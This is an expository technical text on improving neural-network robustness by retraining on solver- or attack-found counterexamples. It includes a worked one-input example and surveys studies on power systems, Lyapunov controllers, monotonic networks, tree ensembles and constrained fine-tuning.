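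Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, added 50 counterexamples, without extra weight, to the training data of two MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy on images altered by PGD fell by 0.4 percentage points for one MNIST network but rose by 1.5 points for the other and by 2.5 points for the CIFAR-10 network. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images fell by 7.3 points. Fifty images among 50,000 are unlikely to have caused such a large loss, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain much of it.

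Kronqvist (2024), in the lecture *Building upon MIP and "classical" optimization techniques*, attributes the weak effect to the added images making up only a tiny share of the training data. He also considers it infeasible to generate many of them with a solver, because each requires solving a separate mixed-integer programme. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary are more optimistic, writing that the test accuracy of their ship and plane network could rise from 84% to nearly 95% if it trained on flip points or received more detailed images. However, they give one figure for both remedies, so it is unclear how much flip points contribute.

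If a simulator can compute the right answers, the search can also show where to collect more training data. *Closing the Loop* (2022) describes two ways to do this for networks used in power systems. The first draws many random inputs, such as a million, keeps those whose outputs fall in a chosen range, and computes the true answer for a selection of them. The second uses a mixed-integer programme to search whole regions for inputs that produce such outputs, then samples new training data there. For a network that classifies power grids as secure or insecure, *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) suggests either resampling the boundary or retraining on counterexamples. Changing the inputs by 0.1% could alter that network's classification of 4.2% of the test samples.

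Exact searches can reveal gaps that random samples miss. The networks in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) predict how to run power stations at the lowest cost within the grid's physical limits. A mixed-integer solver found worst-case violations of those limits that were on average 6.7 times as large as the worst in the training and test data combined, and up to 32.7 times. These worst cases lay at the edges of the training data's range, and training on a wider range reduced them without needing to add any of the found inputs to the training set.

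### Retraining the example network

The one-input example network shows how much adding a single input to the training data can achieve. Its score difference is m = 2.5 − 0.5·h₁ − w·h₂, where h₁ = max(x + 3, 0), h₂ = max(−x − 0.5, 0) and the weight w starts at 3. The seed is x = 0, and the classes tie at x = −1 and x = 2. Training here changes only w, to keep the arithmetic simple, and stops as soon as m reaches 0.1 at the added input.

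The search for the nearest input with m ≤ −0.1 returns x = −1.04. There h₁ = 1.96 and h₂ = 0.54, so m = 1.52 − 0.54w. Giving this input the seed's label means raising m from −0.1 to 0.1, which requires w = 2.63. This change moves the boundary from −1 to about −1.09.

The search for the largest violation within 1.5 of the seed returns x = −1.5, where h₁ = 1.5, h₂ = 1 and m = 1.75 − w. Raising m to 0.1 there requires w = 1.65, which moves the boundary to about −1.59. Training on the worst input moves the boundary more than six times as far as training on the nearest one.

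Training on the nearest input helps so little because that input lies just past the old boundary, and the new boundary ends up just past the input. With w = 2.63, m changes by 2.13 per unit of x, so a margin of 0.1 at x = −1.04 puts the new boundary only 0.1/2.13 ≈ 0.047 beyond that point. The worst input lies at the far edge of the region, so correcting it also corrects everything between it and the old boundary. This advantage is much weaker for images, where the network may still be wrong in hundreds of other directions.

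The worst input is the better choice only if its label is certain. Suppose the true class changes at x = −1.3, so that −1.5 belongs to the rival class and the network had classified it correctly. Before retraining, the network is wrong between −1.3 and −1, an interval 0.3 wide. Training on x = −1.04 reduces the width to 0.21. Training on x = −1.5 with the seed's label causes the opposite mistake between −1.59 and −1.3, an interval 0.29 wide. The worst input is safe to use if a specification guarantees that no disturbance up to 1.5 changes the right answer. If nobody has checked the labels that far out, the developer should use the nearest input or a smaller radius.

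Real training can change the other weights too. It could correct x = −1.04 by raising the constant from 2.5 to 2.7, which moves the left boundary to −1.08 but moves the right one from 2 to 2.4. If the inputs between 2 and 2.4 belong to the rival class, the network would then misclassify them. Training on clean examples from that range as well would discourage this change, so the developer should not train on found inputs alone.

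### Alternating between search and training

A single round of retraining moves the boundary and may leave, or create, other counterexamples. The next procedure therefore repeats the search.

1. Train the network on the clean data.
2. Search for counterexamples around every training seed, or over the whole region that the requirement covers.
3. If the solver proves that there are none, stop.
4. Otherwise, label the new counterexamples and add them to those from earlier rounds.
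5. Retrain on the combined data and return to step 2, unless the budget has run out.

Keeping the earlier counterexamples makes the network less likely to fail on them again. Their number grows with every round, so the developer may have to reduce the weight of each one to keep them from outweighing the clean data.

Suppose the example network must keep the same answer for every input within 1.5 of the seed, and each round adds the nearest input with m ≤ −0.1 to the training data. As before, training changes only w.

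| Round | Input added | New weight w | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.04 | 2.63 | −1.09 |
| 2 | −1.13 | 2.31 | −1.19 |
| 3 | −1.24 | 2.05 | −1.31 |
| 4 | −1.37 | 1.82 | −1.45 |

After the fourth round, the nearest input with m ≤ −0.1 is at −1.53, outside the required radius. A search with this margin would find nothing and the loop would stop, although the network still misclassifies the inputs between −1.5 and −1.45. The final check must therefore prove that m stays above zero throughout the radius. Adding the worst input to the training data would have made m positive there in the first round.

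Researchers use this kind of loop to train controllers that are provably stable. Alongside the controller, they train a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the system a number that must fall at each step until the system comes to rest, like the energy of a marble settling in a bowl. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) alternates between a learner, which adjusts the controller and the Lyapunov function by gradient descent, and a falsifier, which searches for states that violate the conditions. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) uses mixed-integer programmes for the search, so finding no violation proves the controller stable. It either adds any violating states to the training set or minimises the largest violation directly, without a training set.

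These loops don't need anyone to label the states, because the loss measures how badly each state violates the conditions. A classifier has no such rule for deciding whether an altered 5 is still a 5.

Later work on controllers does not rely on exact search at every stage. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) combines gradient-based approximate checks during training with a mixed-integer verifier. This is sensible because the final network needs a proof, and any proof made earlier stops applying once training changes the network. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied controllers that receive only sensor readings instead of the system's true state. Earlier methods had mostly not scaled far enough to give guarantees for such controllers. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural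 Control* (2024) also covers them. These controllers need an additional network to estimate the state, so the search has to cover estimation errors as well as states.

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) report more detailed results for a similar loop in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*. They wanted predictions that never move the wrong way when certain features rise. For example, a house's predicted value should not fall when it gains a room. For each training example, a logic-based solver varied only those features and found the worst violation in each direction. Searching the whole input space for the worst pair of inputs would have been much slower, at 48 minutes for one feature, and might have returned unrealistic examples.

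An invented house has no known price, so Sivaraman and colleagues labelled it with the average of the network's predictions. Suppose the network values a three-room house from the training data at 300,000 dollars, but the same house at 340,000 with two rooms and 260,000 with four. All three houses, including the original, receive the label 300,000. For classification, they gave the invented inputs the training example's label.

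On average, the loop removed 62% of the counterexamples on test data. The mean squared error for house prices fell from 14.37 to 11.66 in the best case, and the error for car fuel consumption fell from 9.33 to 8.63. These errors varied by about 2 to 3 between repetitions, so the smaller improvement could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on the two classification tasks hardly changed.

Because 38% of the counterexamples remained, Sivaraman and colleagues also corrected individual predictions. When the network predicts a house's price, the solver searches for a version of the house with fewer rooms and a higher predicted price. If it finds one, the system reports the highest such price instead. This correction guarantees that an extra room never lowers the reported price. It takes a few seconds per prediction on small networks and works whether or not the network has been trained on counterexamples.

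In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) generated new altered inputs throughout the training of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their classifier distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. Before training each of its 1,000 trees, they used a fast approximate search to alter up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image, aiming to make the current classifier as wrong as possible. They then trained the new tree on the 11,876 original images and an altered copy of each, all with the correct labels. Training used more than 11 million altered images in total, but each tree trained on fewer than 24,000 images. They used a mixed-integer solver to measure the final classifier's robustness, but not to generate training data.

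The test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, a difference of about one image in 1,990. An attacker had to change more pixels to fool the hardened classifier than to fool any other classifier in the comparison. However, the solver could not finish its search on the hardened classifier even in a day, so the pixel result is based on the best attacks it found within an hour.

Under L1, L2 and L-infinity distance, the hardened trees were significantly easier to fool than the originals. This finding is firmer because an unfinished search can only overestimate the minimum distortion. Developers should therefore test a retrained model under several distance measures, including ones not used in training. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) cites the same side effect and, like Kantchelian and colleagues, uses mixed-integer programming as its strongest test of robustness.

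### Fine-tuning with constraints

Zhao and Kronqvist designed a method for developers who have only a few counterexamples. It keeps the inputs fixed and uses an optimiser to choose the weights.

1. Collect a few counterexamples whose labels are certain.
2. Look for the smallest change to the network's weights that meets two conditions. The right class must outscore every other class on each counterexample, and the loss on the clean training data must not rise.
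3. Replace both conditions with linear approximations, using their slopes at the current weights, and solve the resulting quadratic programme.
4. Recompute the slopes at the new weights, add the new constraints to the old ones and solve again.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, choose the solution with the preferred balance between correcting the counterexamples and keeping the clean loss low.

The approximation is necessary because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. In the example network, w appears only in the last layer, so the constraint 1.52 − 0.54w ≥ 0.1 is already linear, and the smallest change that satisfies it lowers w to 2.63. If the weight on h₁ can change too, the smallest overall change lowers that weight from 0.5 to 0.405 and w only to 2.97. This change moves the left boundary to −1.08, but it also moves the right one from 2 to 3.17, outside the input range.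 A small change in the weights can alter many answers, so the condition on the clean loss is essential.

Wrong labels are especially harmful here because a constraint built from a wrong label requires the network to predict that label, whereas in ordinary training many correct examples can outweigh a wrong one. The number of counterexamples also has to stay small. With ten classes, each one adds nine constraints per round, so 50 counterexamples produce 9,000 constraints in 20 rounds.

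Zhao and Kronqvist generated their counterexamples with PGD rather than a mixed-integer solver. They attacked the training images and kept the worst violations for each class, so these inputs resemble x = −1.5 in the example more than x = −1.04. The table gives the best PGD result from three settings of the balance in step 5. The clean accuracies are for the original network and the one fine-tuned on 50 counterexamples.

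| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after | PGD accuracy, original | With 10 counterexamples | With 50 counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 41,000 parameters | 97.8%, 97.8% | 3.7% | 43.6% | 62.4% |
| MNIST, 163,000 parameters | 98.6%, 98.5% | 4.0% | 45.9% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 175,000 parameters | 82.8%, 82.3% | 30.5% | 36.4% | 43.5% |

These gains are far larger than those from adding 50 images to the training data, which never raised PGD accuracy by more than 2.5 points. But that comparison favours fine-tuning, because the added images had no extra weight. The balance setting also had a large effect on PGD accuracy. On the smaller MNIST network, weighting the clean loss more heavily reduced it from 62.4% to 45.9%, while clean accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points.

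The evaluation used only FGSM and PGD, so a stronger attack might find many more errors. On CIFAR-10, PGD took only three steps. The fine-tuned network was 43.5% accurate under PGD but 41.4% accurate under FGSM, which takes a single step. A well-tuned PGD attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as FGSM, so the CIFAR-10 figure probably overstates the network's robustness.

Fine-tuning with 50 counterexamples was also slow. On a laptop without a graphics card, it took about 3 hours for the smaller MNIST network, 9 hours for the larger one and 30 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Zhao and Kronqvist expect parallel computation to shorten these times considerably.

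They also prove that a finite set of counterexamples can be enough to make a network robust around every training image that it classifies correctly, provided the optimiser can satisfy all the constraints. Each corrected input protects a small neighbourhood, and enough neighbourhoods cover the whole region. But the number required can be enormous. If each neighbourhood were a box half as wide as the region around a 784-pixel image, covering that one region would take 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. The evidence that the method is practical therefore comes from the experiments, where a few corrections evidently changed the network's behaviour far beyond the neighbourhoods used in the proof.

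### Do exact counterexamples make better training data?

A solver-based procedure has to do better than ordinary adversarial training, in which PGD generates new altered images throughout training. Carlini and colleagues found in 2017 that PGD training raised the average exact L-infinity distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. These averages cover the 35 pairs of image and target digit for which their solver finished on both the ordinary and the PGD-trained version of their small MNIST network.

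Because these distances are exact, the improvement holds against every possible attack on those images. The CW attack came about equally close to the true minimum on both versions of the network, so the improvement was not merely a result of making gradients less useful to attacks. Still, on 7 of the 35 pairs, PGD training brought the nearest counterexample closer, by 12.8% on average. The sample is also small and excludes every pair that the solver could not finish.

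None of the experiments with detailed results measures how much more exact counterexamples help than gradient-found ones for the same amount of computation. Carlini and colleagues and Zhao and Kronqvist trained on PGD examples, and Kantchelian and colleagues trained on the results of an approximate search. Sivaraman and colleagues trained on a solver's counterexamples, but compared their networks only with networks trained without counterexamples and with other monotonic models.

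A fair test would train two copies of a network, one on inputs found by the solver and the other on inputs found by an attack. Both copies would get the same seeds, labelling rules and total computing time, and any time saved in finding inputs would be used to find more of them or to train for longer. Exact searches around seeds held out from training would then show which copy had the larger minimum distortion.

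The difference would probably be small where attacks succeed. In Marro and Lombardi's tests, a pool of attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest counterexample by only about 2% to 5% on average, so both copies would train on inputs at nearly the same distance from the seeds. The solver is more useful on seeds for which attacks find nothing. At the largest radius that Tjeng and colleagues tested, PGD missed 43% of the vulnerable images, which would be left out of training that used only PGD's successes. A sensible compromise is to run attacks on every seed and use the solver only on a sample of the seeds for which they fail.

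Some recent work does not use individual counterexamples. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) adds a penalty to the training loss for the worst violation possible anywhere in the input range. The penalty uses an upper bound from CROWN, the fast bounding method on which α,β-CROWN builds, and α,β-CROWN then checks the finished network. The worst inputs need no labels, because the grid's limits define a violation. In the study, random sampling failed to uncover the worst violations.

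### Why robust training is harder than attack

Marro and Lombardi prove that making a ReLU network robust is, in the worst case, harder than attacking it. An attack only has to find one input x′ in the allowed region that changes the network's answer, whereas robust training has to find weights θ for which no x′ in the region changes the answer. Checking a proposed set of weights means proving that no counterexample exists, which is also a hard problem.

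Attacking a network is NP-complete, while robust training is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which most researchers believe is strictly harder. If they are right, then roughly speaking, even a machine that instantly answered every verification question would have no fast general way to find weights that make the network robust. Robust training remains Σ₂ᴾ-complete even if the network only has to be robust around a single seed. The problem allows restrictions on the weights. Without them it would be trivial, because a network whose weights are all zero gives the same answer everywhere.

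Particular cases can still be easy. In the example network, any w from 0 up to just below 1.75 keeps m positive throughout the radius of 1.5, and one line of arithmetic is enough to find such a value. Marro and Lombardi stress that their theorem covers only the worst case, but they think it helps explain why researchers so often break new defences. The theorem also means that developers have no general guarantee that the loop between solver and training will finish quickly, even if each search is fast.

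### When retraining fails

The most common problem after retraining is a new counterexample near a seed that was safe before. Any change to the weights invalidates the earlier proofs, so the developer has to search again around those seeds as well as the ones the network originally got wrong. The Carlini experiment shows that some seeds can become more fragile even when the network improves a lot on average. A report on a retrained network should therefore state how many seeds got worse.

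Lost accuracy on clean data is easier to detect, but an average can also conceal it. If 5% of the test images belong to one class, the network can lose 20 points of accuracy on that class while overall accuracy falls by only one point. The developer should decide how much accuracy each class may lose before retraining, since a loss is tempting to accept after seeing the gain in robustness. If a class exceeds its limit, giving the found inputs less weight or adding clean examples from that class may help.

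Training on found inputs with wrong labels can teach the network new mistakes. In Riccio and Tonella's study, copying the seed's label to every valid house-number image would have mislabelled more than half of them. A falling number of counterexamples would not reveal the problem, because the search uses the same wrong labels and would count the network's new mistakes as correct answers. People should therefore relabel a random sample of the inputs in every round, especially if the search radius grows.

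The solver may make the loop too slow to continue before any of these problems stops it. At the speeds Tjeng and colleagues measured, one search around each of the 60,000 MNIST training images would take 2.4 days for their easiest network and 94 days for their PGD-trained network of the same size. A hundred machines could finish the slower job in about a day, but the next round would take another day.

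Retraining can make each search slower or faster, and it is hard to predict which. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver could no longer finish on their hardened trees, but Carlini and colleagues' solver finished more than twice as many searches on the PGD-trained network as on the ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues suspected that fewer ReLUs switched between the seed and the counterexample in the PGD-trained network, but found no significant difference. Before committing to many rounds of searching and retraining, a developer should retrain once and time the solver on a few dozen seeds.
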